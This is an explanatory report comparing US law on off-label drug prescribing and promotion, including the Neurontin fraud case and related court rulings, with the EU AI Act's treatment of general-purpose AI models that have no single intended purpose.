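# Off-label drug use as an analogy for regulating general-purpose AI models

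## What does US law allow when a drug is used for something it was not approved for?

Off-label use is the use of an approved medical product for a condition, patient group, dose or route that its label does not cover. Doctors in the United States do this lawfully and often. People who write about AI rules study the practice because the EU's AI Act sorts many AI systems by the purpose their provider intends, but a general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and has no single purpose. American regulators have dealt with a seemingly similar mismatch for decades, because they check a drug for stated uses and doctors then prescribe it for others.

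### What the FDA approves

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that oversees drugs and medical devices, approves a drug for particular uses, called indications. An indication is a disease or condition, often in a specified group of patients.

A manufacturer seeking approval for a drug must specify the intended uses in its application and show through clinical trials that the drug is safe and effective for each one. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, explained this requirement in *United States v. Caronia* (2012). Congress has required proof of safety since 1938 and proof of effectiveness since 1962. In a case about gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that reached the market in the 1990s, the First Circuit put the requirement at two favorable randomized, double-blind trials for each use (*In re Neurontin Marketing and Sales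 Practices Litigation*, 2013). In such trials, chance determines which patients get the drug, and neither they nor their doctors know who got it.

If the evidence satisfies the agency, it approves the drug and the text of its label. The label is the full prescribing information, a long technical document. According to Klasmeier's *FDA, Medical Communications, and Intended Use*, it names the condition and the patients the drug is for, explains the data behind the approval, and sets out the risks, including the uncertainties that matter in treatment. It does not include everything known about the drug. Klasmeier quotes Robert Temple's 1974 remark that labeling cannot be "both authoritative and avant-garde."

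The FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) explains why the agency reviews each use of a drug separately. Evidence that a product works safely for one use "provides no guarantee" that it will do so for another. The FDA also considers an ineffective drug harmful, even if it has no side effects, because a patient who takes it may miss out on a treatment that works. The agency argues that Congress chose review before sale because penalties after sale come too late for the people already hurt.

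Whether a use is off-label depends on what the manufacturer has proved to the FDA, and it is a poor guide to whether the use is good medicine. A use can be missing from the label because the trials went badly, because nobody ran them, or because the manufacturer never asked the FDA to approve it.

### Why a doctor may prescribe beyond the label

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act governs the introduction of drugs into interstate commerce. It regulates what manufacturers sell and, through the labeling rules, much of what they say about their products. The Act does not generally restrict which patients a doctor may treat with an approved drug. States license doctors and supervise their practice, and the medical profession sets its own standards of care.

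Lawyers often cite 21 U.S.C. 396 for this boundary, but the section covers devices and does not mention drugs. Under it, nothing in the relevant chapter limits a practitioner's authority to prescribe "any legally marketed device" for any condition. Klasmeier writes that the Act "expressly protects" off-label use, but she cites this section as the statutory text and has to rely on other material for drugs.

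For drugs, a doctor's freedom to prescribe off-label rests on how the FDA and the courts read the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, whereas for devices the Act has a specific clause protecting it. The support for this reading is fairly solid. An FDA regulation, 21 CFR 312.2(d), exempts the use of a drug for an unlabeled indication "in the practice of medicine" from the rules on experimental drugs, so a doctor treating a patient off-label does not need the permission that a researcher running a drug trial would need. The FDA also stated in a 1972 notice that Congress had not meant it to interfere with medical practice, and in a 1982 bulletin, quoted by the Second Circuit, it said that unlabeled uses could be "appropriate and rational in certain circumstances." An appeals court took the same view of a drug in *Weaver v. Reagen* (1989). In *Buckman* (2001), a case about bone screws, which are devices,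 the Supreme Court called off-label use an accepted and necessary corollary of the FDA's mission to regulate "without directly interfering with the practice of medicine."

Off-label prescribing has legal limits. The FDA lists several laws that can restrict prescribing even of approved products, including the Controlled Substances Act and state licensing and practice requirements. Vets may use drugs off-label in animals only under set conditions. The FDA can also attach conditions to how a drug reaches patients. When it approved Xyrem, a powerful sedative for people with narcolepsy, it required the most serious kind of warning and allowed only one pharmacy, in Missouri, to distribute the drug nationwide. Doctors could still prescribe Xyrem off-label, but only through this distribution system, which the FDA had designed to detect side effects.

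### How the government proves an intended use

If doctors may prescribe an approved drug for almost anything, its manufacturer has an incentive to win approval for one narrow use and then sell the drug for all the others. To prevent this, US law requires separate approval for each new intended use, meaning a use that the manufacturer objectively intends for its product.

Under 21 CFR 201.128, which the FDA last revised in a rule published in the Federal Register (2021), "objective intent" means the intent that a firm's words and conduct show, regardless of what it privately wanted or publicly disclaims. Evidence of this intent can include labeling claims, advertising, oral or written statements by the firm or its representatives, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which the firm distributes the product. If a distributor or seller intends uses that the original manufacturer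 did not, the distributor or seller must supply adequate labeling for those uses.

In some cases that the FDA relies on, courts considered more than sellers' claims about their products. In one, sellers offered balloons of laughing gas in the parking lot of a rock concert and made no claims about it. The court reasoned that they did not need to, because buyers could tell from the setting what the gas was for. In another, vendors sold a cocaine substitute as "incense" labeled "not for drug use," and the court disregarded that label.

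Drug and device companies have long argued that only promotional claims should count as evidence of a product's intended use. The FDA rejected this in 2021 because a firm could then escape regulation by keeping quiet or printing a false disclaimer. Lower courts have mostly sided with the agency, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question. The majority left it open in a tobacco case in 2000, though four dissenting justices pointed out that the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act contains the word "intended" and not the word "claimed." Most of the FDA's examples involve people disguising a product that they had no approval to sell for any medical use. By contrast, when doctors start prescribing an approved drug for a new use, its maker may know about that use without having done anything to bring it about.

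Under the old text of the FDA's intended-use regulation, a manufacturer that knew of an unapproved use had to provide adequate labeling for it, as the agency acknowledged in its economic analysis of the later change. Read literally, this requirement would have applied to any firm that followed the medical journals. The FDA proposed new wording in 2015, issued a different version in January 2017, postponed it after receiving a petition against it, and proposed another version in 2020. The version that took effect on September 1, 2021 provides that a firm does not intend an unapproved new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing the drug for it. The FDA maintained that this only described its existing practice.

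The word "solely" is important there because a manufacturer's knowledge of off-label use still counts when there is other evidence of intent, such as a sales plan or a talk to doctors. Klasmeier thinks the 2021 rule gives the government more latitude against manufacturers whose products have widespread off-label uses. She wrote as co-counsel to an industry group that had petitioned the FDA on these questions, so she was not a neutral reader, but the text does not settle the point. In mid-July 2026, the parallel section for devices, *Meaning of intended uses*, still opened with the same definition of objective intent in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of its regulations.

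### Why promotion can make a drug misbranded

The Act does not expressly ban off-label promotion, so prosecutors rely on its misbranding provisions. A drug is misbranded if its labeling lacks "adequate directions for use," and the FDA takes "use" to mean intended use. When a company promotes its epilepsy drug for migraine, the promotion is evidence that the company intends the drug for migraine. Because the approved label contains no directions for treating migraine, the drug is misbranded. Shipping a misbranded drug across state lines is a crime, ordinarily a misdemeanor but a felony if there is fraud or an earlier conviction.

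If a drug's label lacks directions for an off-label use, the company cannot fix the problem by adding them itself. In *Caronia*, the government argued that no directions could be adequate for an off-label use. The company has to apply for approval of the new use, which requires trials.

Klasmeier describes two further theories. Under the first, a company that markets an approved drug for an unapproved purpose is selling a new, unapproved drug for that purpose. Under the second, the promotional material is false or misleading labeling. She explains that the FDA uses this theory less because it would have to wait for the company to make a claim and then prove in court that the claim was wrong. Under the other two theories, the burden of producing evidence stays with the manufacturer, where Congress placed it.

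*Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals*, a study of whistleblower complaints, gives the usual policy rationale for restricting off-label promotion: marketing can spread a use that no good evidence supports, and it weakens the incentive to run the trials that would supply the evidence. A company that can market a drug for migraine without a migraine trial has little reason to pay for one.

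### The gabapentin case

Gabapentin, sold as Neurontin, is the standard example. Parke-Davis, a division of Warner-Lambert, developed it, and on December 30, 1993, the FDA approved it only as an add-on to other drugs for partial seizures in adults with epilepsy, at up to 1,800 mg a day. The market for that use was small. According to the First Circuit, Parke-Davis expected in 1994 that the drug would earn about $500 million in profit over the life of its patent.

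Starting in 1995, the company set out to increase that figure. According to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million to Resolve Criminal & Civil Health Care* (2004), it promoted Neurontin for bipolar disorder, several kinds of pain, migraine, attention deficit disorder, restless legs and other conditions. It also promoted the drug as a sole treatment for epilepsy, which the FDA had refused to approve, and for bipolar disorder after a study in which a placebo did as well or better. Sales representatives raised off-label uses with doctors who had not asked about them. "Medical liaisons" presented themselves, often falsely, as scientific experts. The company paid doctors to attend "consultants meetings" where they did little consulting, and gave them trips to Hawaii and the Atlanta Olympics. At one supposedly independent educational event, it planted people in the audience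 to ask questions that would help promote the drug.

Warner-Lambert also decided not to seek approval for any of the new uses of Neurontin. It was developing a successor drug and feared that approval of the new uses would let cheap generic copies of Neurontin compete with the successor. The firm therefore had a commercial incentive to keep the new uses off the label even as sales for them grew.

Sales grew to more than $2 billion in 2003. By then the drug had a second approved use, the nerve pain that can follow shingles, but the manufacturer's team estimated that only about a tenth of that year's prescriptions were for approved uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs spent $287,000 on the drug in 1994 and $43.2 million in 2002.

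David Franklin, who worked at Parke-Davis as a medical liaison for about five months in 1996, brought the case to light. In August of that year he sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf and share in the money recovered. He argued that the promotion had caused federal health programs to pay for prescriptions they should not have covered. The suit stayed sealed for more than three years while the government considered joining it.

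In May 2004 Warner-Lambert agreed to plead guilty to two felony counts and pay $430 million. This consisted of a $240 million criminal fine, $152 million for the federal and state shares of Medicaid (the health program for people on low incomes), and $38 million for harm to consumers and a program to undo the effects of the marketing. Franklin received about $24.6 million. In its plea, the company admitted promoting the drug for unapproved uses but did not admit fraud, as the First Circuit was careful to note.

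The Justice Department conceded that illegal marketing did not cause all of the off-label prescribing. The best evidence of how much it did cause emerged in a later suit by Kaiser, a large health plan that had paid for many of the prescriptions. Meredith Rosenthal, a health economist at Harvard, compared promotional spending with prescribing patterns over time and concluded that the marketing accounted for 99.4% of prescriptions for bipolar disorder, 70% of those for neuropathic pain and 27.9% of those for migraine. She assumed that all off-label marketing was fraudulent, and the defendants' expert found no significant effect when he reran the analysis with other assumptions. The trial court accepted her numbers, the jury awarded Kaiser $47 million, which was tripled under the law, and the First Circuit upheld the result. Even the migraine figure, the lowest of the three, would mean that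 marketing caused more than a quarter of the prescriptions for that condition, which doctors were supposed to write on their own judgment.

The manufacturer committed a crime in how it got those doctors to prescribe gabapentin off-label, but none of them broke the Act by writing the prescriptions.

### Free speech and what firms may tell doctors

The ban on promotion is open to challenge because it is not clear that the government can punish a manufacturer for giving doctors true information about off-label uses. Doctors can legally prescribe drugs for these uses and want information about them, and the manufacturer often has the most.

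Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, whose active ingredient, GHB, has been used in sexual assaults. In October 2005 he told a doctor that Xyrem could help with fibromyalgia, chronic pain and other conditions outside its label. He called it "a very safe drug" and suggested diagnosis codes for the insurance forms. The doctor was cooperating with the government, and the conversation was recorded. A jury convicted Caronia of one misdemeanor, conspiracy to introduce a misbranded drug, and the judge gave him a year of probation, 100 hours of community service and a $25 assessment.

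In December 2012 the Second Circuit threw out the conviction, with one judge dissenting. The majority found that the government's reading of the Act restricted speech based on its content, because firms could discuss approved uses but not others, and on its speaker, because doctors and academics could say things that a sales representative could not. Such restrictions need a strong justification. The court accepted that drug safety and the integrity of the approval process were substantial interests, but doubted that the ban served them directly, because off-label use itself remained legal. It therefore read the Act narrowly. *Second Circuit Vacates Misbranding Conviction for Pharmaceutical Representative on First Amendment Grounds* (Brownlee, Taylor and Gould, 2012) quotes the court's conclusion that the government cannot prosecute manufacturers or their representatives "for speech promoting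 the lawful, off-label use" of an approved drug.

*Caronia* did not end the ban. The government argued on appeal that it had used Caronia's words only as evidence of an intended use. The court disagreed, because prosecutors at trial had treated the promotion itself as the crime and brought it up more than forty times in their closing arguments. The court assumed, without deciding, that promotion may serve as evidence of intended use. The ruling also binds only courts in three states, and it does not protect false or misleading claims, so it would not have covered much of the Neurontin campaign. A federal court in New York followed it in 2015 in a dispute over a heart drug. But in December 2023 the First Circuit largely sided with the FDA in *Facteau*, and the agency cites that ruling in an addendum to its legal analysis, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communication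 of Scientific Information* (2025).

In January 2025, the FDA issued guidance for firms that, on their own initiative, send scientific information about an unapproved use to professionals who prescribe for or treat individual patients. A firm may share journal articles, clinical guidelines, textbooks and material from digital reference services, and may add its own presentation. If it follows the recommendations, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication by itself as evidence of a new intended use, even if the firm knows that doctors already prescribe the drug that way.

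Under the recommendations, the material has to be truthful and give doctors what they need to judge its strengths and weaknesses. The underlying studies have to be scientifically sound. Randomized double-blind trials are the model, though well-designed observational studies can qualify. A firm should not send out an unreliable study, even if it discloses all the flaws. It is harder to police which studies a firm leaves out. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*, a case study based on documents from the Neurontin litigation, makes this point about earlier FDA guidance on journal articles, since a company can pass on only the favorable articles even when each one is accurate.

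Guidance of this kind does not bind the FDA or anyone else. This guidance also had not taken effect by March 20, 2026, more than a year after publication, when the FDA still described it on its website as "not for current implementation." In parts of it, the FDA asks firms to disclose information, and US law requires the White House budget office to clear such requests first.

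## How well does off-label prescribing work, and who answers for harm?

When the FDA has not reviewed a use, the doctor has to judge the evidence, if there is any. To find out how well this works, researchers need to know what each prescription was for, which ordinary records often leave out. Two studies had this information, one from a survey of American doctors and the other from unusually detailed electronic records in Quebec.

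### How much evidence supports off-label prescriptions

*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated how often American doctors prescribed off-label in 2001. According to Dartmouth Medical School's press release on the study, *Doctors Widely Prescribe Drugs For Uses Not Approved by the FDA* (2006), about 3,500 doctors reported on the patients they saw on two consecutive workdays each quarter, which gave 403,957 encounters. The researchers looked at the 100 most-used drugs and 60 other common ones chosen at random. For each drug and diagnosis, they checked whether the FDA had approved the use and, if not, whether strong scientific evidence supported it.

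They estimated that 21% of uses were off-label, or about 150 million that year (95% confidence interval 127 to 173 million). Of those, 73% had little or no scientific support (61% to 84%). About 15% of all uses of these drugs were therefore both off-label and poorly supported. Gabapentin, the drug in the Neurontin case, had the highest off-label share of any drug, at 83%.

The 73% is the share of off-label prescriptions for uses that DRUGDEX, a widely used reference work on drugs, did not list with at least good evidence. An untested use therefore counted as unsupported even if it worked. DRUGDEX also has gaps, according to American Medical News (2009). The study did not follow patients, so it cannot show how they fared, and it cannot explain why their doctors chose these drugs. Some doctors may not have known they were prescribing off-label. In a national survey reported by American Medical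 News, doctors correctly identified whether the FDA had approved a drug for a given use only about half the time.

Researchers have not replaced the 2001 data with anything as broad. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, a 2025 paper on an antidepressant, still cites the 21% figure and describes comprehensive measurement as sparse. It also cites Berger and colleagues' finding that off-label use made up as much as 43% of a new drug's prescriptions within six months of approval. Estimates for some fields are much higher. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites figures of 50% to 75% for cancer therapies and reports that 62% of pediatric visits in one large study led to an off-label prescription. These estimates measure different things, so they do not show whether the overall share has risen since 2001.

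### Whether off-label use does more harm

Eguale, Buckeridge, Verma and colleagues (2016) studied harm directly in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, using records from primary care clinics in Quebec, where the software let doctors enter the reason for each treatment and its outcome. They followed 46,021 patients, who received 151,305 new prescriptions from 2005 through 2009, until treatment stopped or the study ended in December 2010. About 12% of the prescriptions were off-label, and 81% of those lacked strong evidence, according to the medical news site HMP Global Learning Network.

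Off-label prescriptions led to 19.7 adverse drug events per 10,000 person-months, compared with 12.5 for on-label prescriptions. (A person-month is one patient followed for one month.) The difference is roughly one extra event for every 1,400 months of treatment. After adjustment for other differences in the records, the rate was 44% higher for off-label use than for on-label use (95% confidence interval 30% to 60%), and 54% higher for off-label uses without strong evidence (37% to 72%).

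For off-label uses with strong evidence, the adjusted rate was only 10% higher than for on-label use, with an interval from 12% lower to 38% higher. The researchers called the risk the same, which is a little too strong because this group included only about 3,400 prescriptions and the data are also compatible with a moderate increase.

The study did not randomly assign patients to on-label or off-label treatment, so the groups may have differed from the start. Tobias Dreischulte, a pharmacist in the Scottish health service, argued in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events* (2015) that patients who get drugs off-label are probably more vulnerable to side effects, which may be why the original trials excluded them. But if vulnerability explained the whole difference, the well-supported off-label uses would probably have a clearly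 higher rate too. They did not, which gives some reason to think that the quality of the evidence matters. The study also measured only harm, and a drug with more side effects can still be a patient's best option.

The evidence on children is thinner. *Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders* covered 230 children with epilepsy, psychiatric conditions or other neurological disorders at an Italian hospital. About 13% of both on-label and off-label prescriptions led to an adverse reaction. Children who took two or more off-label drugs had higher odds of a reaction, but the estimate for three such drugs ranged from about 3 to 87 times the odds, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

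### Why doctors prescribe off-label and firms leave the label alone

Many patients would have no drug treatment, or no good one, if doctors kept to the label. Trials have historically excluded children and pregnant women, so labels often do not cover them. People with rare diseases may have no approved treatment, and cancer patients may have tried all the approved ones. Simon (2026), in *Off-Label Inducement*, notes that in some areas of pediatrics and oncology an off-label drug is the standard of care. Off-label prescribing also lets doctors act on a new finding without waiting for a manufacturer to apply to the FDA and the agency to decide.

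Off-label prescribing can also produce new findings, since doctors notice when a drug helps with something unexpected. But *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing* points out that a single doctor may treat too few patients to tell a real effect from a placebo effect or from people getting better on their own. A trial is the usual way to find out whether the effect is real.

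But trials are slow and expensive, and the manufacturer earns money from off-label prescriptions without them. The Congressional Research Service, in *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*, notes that once doctors have accepted a new use, a firm may decide that approval is not worth the investment. A trial might also fail and put existing sales at risk. The more common an off-label use becomes, the less the firm may gain from testing it. Warner-Lambert's worry about generic competition was another reason not to seek approval for new uses of Neurontin.

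### What checks a use after approval

State licensing and malpractice law are the most direct controls on the prescriber. A license covers medical practice in general, so the state does not review each use in advance. A patient who sues for malpractice must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, and prescribing off-label does not prove this. If most specialists have adopted a poorly tested use, their testimony can protect a doctor who did the same. Lawsuits are also expensive. Simon writes that private claims are typically limited to severe harm, such as death or permanent paralysis, which leaves out many unpleasant but not disabling side effects.

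Insurers can refuse to pay for off-label uses. Medicaid programs have to cover an off-label use only if at least one of three listed compendia, reference works that include DRUGDEX, supports it, according to the National Health Law Program's *Medicaid Off-Label Drugs* (2022). Medicare pays for off-label cancer drugs on a similar basis, with five compendia, according to the malpractice insurer Coverys. Insurers can apply this test without reviewing the research themselves, but the test depends on how complete and careful the compendia are. Insurers also have to know the diagnosis, and they cannot stop patients from paying privately. The coverage limits did not prevent public programs from spending heavily on off-label Neurontin.

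Adverse event reports can alert regulators and manufacturers to a danger, but they often omit that a use was off-label. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* covers 20,854 German reports from 2000 to 2019, of which only 722 (3.5%) explicitly described the use as off-label. Off-label prescribing is common in pediatrics, so that figure probably misses many cases. Eguale and colleagues recommended that future electronic records include the reason for each treatment, so that researchers could routinely compare on-label and off-label safety.

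Under *21 CFR § 201.57* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the FDA may require a drug's label to warn about an off-label use if doctors commonly prescribe the drug for that use and it carries "a clinically significant risk or hazard." The agency may also require a statement that evidence for a common use is lacking, but only if most of the evidence shows that the drug does not work for that use or that its benefits do not generally outweigh its risks. An unstudied use would not meet that condition. The FDA does not have to use either power, and both apply only once a use, or at least a belief in it, is common. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for that use despite a warning.

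### How far the manufacturer's duty to warn extends

Patients can also sue the manufacturer under state law. Manufacturers ordinarily have to warn consumers about the risks of their products, but courts across the country make an exception for prescription drugs. Rybicki and Sacks (2025), two defense-side lawyers, explain that under the learned-intermediary rule, the manufacturer meets its duty by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. One reason for the rule is that the doctor is supposed to understand the technical information and apply it to the patient. Courts also want to protect the relationship between doctor and patient, and Bexis (2026), a defense-side blogger, traces this reason through several decisions.

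The rule works only if the doctor has the information, which the manufacturer may withhold. This happened in *Proctor v. Davis* (Illinois Appellate Court, 1997). In 1959 the FDA approved Depo-Medrol, a steroid made by Upjohn, for injection into muscles, joints and lesions. Eye doctors soon began injecting it near the eye, and Upjohn encouraged them. It sent them free vials, gave one doctor $3,000, and ordered 2,500 reprints of his article, which omitted his "very unsatisfactory" animal experiments. A company doctor privately called another physician's data on the use "almost worthless." Upjohn considered applying for approval of this use, which would probably have required animal studies, but decided against it.

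In 1983 an ophthalmologist, Michael Davis, was treating Meyer Proctor for an inflamed eye and accidentally injected a drug made by Upjohn into the eye itself. Proctor went blind in that eye, and surgeons later removed it. Every ophthalmologist who testified about the standard of care called Davis's choice of treatment appropriate, and the jury cleared him. It found Upjohn liable for failing to warn and awarded Proctor about $3 million in compensation and $124.6 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $35 million, and the appeals court cut them to $6.1 million. The appeals court held that doctors could not act as learned intermediaries when Upjohn had not told them how toxic the drug was in the eye and how hard it was to remove.

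One judge dissented, arguing that eye doctors already knew the danger from the medical literature and that a slip of the needle had caused the injury. In 1980 Upjohn had proposed a label change to the FDA that listed blindness among the reactions to injections around the eye. Two months before Proctor's injury, the FDA told the company to keep the old label for the time being but to add any important new information. The trial court kept this evidence from the jury.

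Upjohn knew about the off-label use and encouraged it, so *Proctor* does not settle what a manufacturer owes patients when it knows less or does less. In *Stiens v. Bausch & Lomb*, a Kentucky case that Alexander (2020) describes, a patient suffered a permanent eye injury after a surgeon used an antibiotic off-label to prevent infection, which was standard practice. The appeals court held in 2020 that the manufacturer had no duty to warn of or test for a risk it had no reason to suspect, and that promoting the use would not change this. This rule is hard on the first patients injured by an untested use, and it gives the manufacturer little reason to look for risks early.

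Other courts have limited the duty further. In *Robak v. Abbott Laboratories* (1992), a federal trial court in Maryland held that a manufacturer has no duty to warn about a use that is not on the label, according to Mondaq's *What The Rule Is And How It Applies*. In *Swayze v. McNeil Laboratories* (1987), which Bexis (2021) discusses, a federal appeals court refused to require a manufacturer either to police doctors who were allegedly giving excessive doses of its anesthetic across Mississippi or to withdraw the drug. State law varies, but a patient's case is strongest when the manufacturer knew of both the use and the danger and did not tell doctors.

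### Whether FDA approval protects the manufacturer

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected a broad version of the defense that a manufacturer cannot be liable for a label the FDA approved. Diana Levine, a professional musician, had gone to a clinic with a migraine and received Phenergan for nausea. A physician assistant injected the drug directly into a vein, a method called IV-push, and some of it reached an artery. Levine developed gangrene and lost her forearm. The label warned about injection into arteries but had no specific warning about IV-push, although using a drip would have almost eliminated the risk. A Vermont jury awarded her $7.4 million, before a deduction for her earlier settlement with the clinic and the clinician.

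Wyeth argued that federal law preempted, or overrode, the state law under which she had sued. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. The majority held that a manufacturer is responsible for its label "at all times" and that an FDA regulation lets it strengthen a warning without waiting for approval. Wyeth could have done so, since at least 20 earlier patients had suffered gangrene and amputations. The Court left an exception for cases with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the change. It also considered such lawsuits useful because the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and manufacturers knew more about their own products.

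Levine received the drug for nausea, which it was approved to treat, so the Court was not ruling on an off-label indication, though there was evidence that the dose exceeded the one on the label. In suits over off-label promotion, manufacturers argue that state law requires a label change that federal law forbids, because they may not add a new use without the FDA's permission. Simon writes that courts often accept this argument, while The Regulatory Review's *Off-Label Drug Use Liability* (2024) notes that they have reached varying conclusions. In one case, a patient died after taking a heart drug as a first treatment, although the FDA had approved it only as a last resort. The brand-name manufacturer had promoted the wider use, but the suit was against a generic manufacturer, and the court held that federal law barred the suit.

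Simon proposes holding a manufacturer liable when its promotion induces a doctor to prescribe negligently. He expects this claim to avoid the conflict with federal labeling law because it would rest on malpractice, which states regulate. The basic proposal would not have helped Meyer Proctor, because the jury cleared Proctor's doctor. Simon recognizes that doctors may act reasonably on poor information, and he suggests either a duty for doctors to ask the manufacturer about the uses it promotes or a version of the claim that does not require negligence.

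## How does the EU AI Act judge a model that has no single purpose?

In American drug law, a drug's intended use limits what its manufacturer may do, but doctors remain free to prescribe it for other uses. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, relies even more on the maker's intent, because an AI system's intended purpose largely decides whether the Act's strict rules apply to it. Most of the duties under these rules fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses the system professionally.

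### How purpose decides which rules apply

Article 3 defines "intended purpose" as the use a provider intends for a system, including the specific context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that lawmakers did not change this definition when they amended the Act in July 2026. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is a use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems.

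The definition of misuse depends on the definition of intended purpose. If a company sells a tool for summarizing meetings, using it to grade exams is misuse. But an assistant sold for any task has almost no uses outside its intended purpose.

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system becomes high-risk. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The entry on hiring, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, covers systems "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons," including those that filter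 applications or evaluate candidates. Two companies could therefore face different rules for the same software if one sells it for sorting invoices and the other for sorting job applications.

The second route does not apply if a system poses no significant risk and does only certain limited things, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. The provider decides this itself but must document the decision and register the system. The exception never covers a system that profiles people.

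Purpose also determines what the provider has to test. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability "to achieve its intended purpose," and Article 9 requires the provider to consider the risks of the intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider of a hiring tool can check how accurately it assesses applications and whether it treats some groups worse than others. No equivalent set of tests exists for a chatbot that people use for thousands of tasks.

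### Who checks a high-risk system

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the Act mostly requires a conformity assessment, a process for showing that the system meets the requirements, rather than a regulator's approval. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas, including employment, carry out this assessment themselves. In biometrics, a provider may do the same if it has fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise, it needs a notified body, an outside organization that governments have designated to assess products. AI in regulated products follows the procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body too.

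This part of the Act is the closest to drug approval because a notified body can refuse a certificate and so keep a product off the market. The provider of a hiring tool does not submit trial results to anyone for approval, but national authorities can later demand the provider's documents and act against it. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III areas without new legislation.

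None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of that law, attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by the time of that update.

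Systems already on the market when the duties start will generally be exempt from them unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A chatbot that its provider rebuilds every few months would probably soon lose this exemption, though the Act does not specify how much change is significant.

### Why lawmakers added duties for models

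The Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models. In a 2023 draft, *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, legal scholar Claire Boine and computer scientist David Rolnick argued that a law modeled on product safety and organized around end uses was a poor fit for systems without a particular end use.

Product-safety law requires the maker to identify a product's uses before sale and make it safe for them, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know what other companies will build with it or what their customers will ask it to do. Responsibility is also hard to assign, because the last company in the chain, which knows the use, may be unable to inspect the training data or correct a fault in the model. The developer can do both but may not know about the use.

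Parliament and the Council of member states added a chapter on general-purpose AI models to the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #7* (2024) quotes the definition, under which such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A general-purpose AI system is a usable product built on such a model. For example, GPT-6 Astra is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that lets people use OpenAI's models. The distinction matters because, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains, the model and the system can have different providers, and duties may apply at both levels.

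The EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models duties that do not depend on an intended purpose. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk," must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

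The Commission has begun to use this part of the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response. An open letter summarized in the same issue complained that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

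The Act's chapter on general-purpose models partly answers Boine and Rolnick's objection, since a developer can no longer avoid all responsibility by pointing out that its model has no particular use. But a developer could comply with every duty in that chapter without finding out whether its model ranks job applicants fairly. That question still falls under the rules for high-risk systems, which depend on a system's intended purpose.

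### When someone else changes the purpose

Article 25 deals with companies further down the chain. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor or other third party takes on the provider's duties in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
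- It modifies the intended purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk," including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the legal provider of that specific system. It must still give the new provider technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. The 2026 amendments spelled out these duties and made breaching them punishable by a fine. But the original provider has none of these duties if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

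This exception is reasonable for a developer that does not want to be drawn into a risky business. But under it, a company that takes over the provider's duties against the developer's wishes has to assess a system it did not build, without any right to the developer's documents.

It is unclear what counts as modifying an intended purpose. Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use intended by the provider, as set out in the provider's own documents, and a customer who types an unusual request does not change those documents. DLA Piper (2026) avoids this difficulty by arguing that the user of a multi-purpose tool determines its specific use and therefore defines its intended purpose "in the regulatory sense." That reading fits the aim of Article 25 better than it fits the definition in Article 3. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the purpose and risk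 class of general-purpose systems can be harder to identify. In May 2026 the Commission was still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

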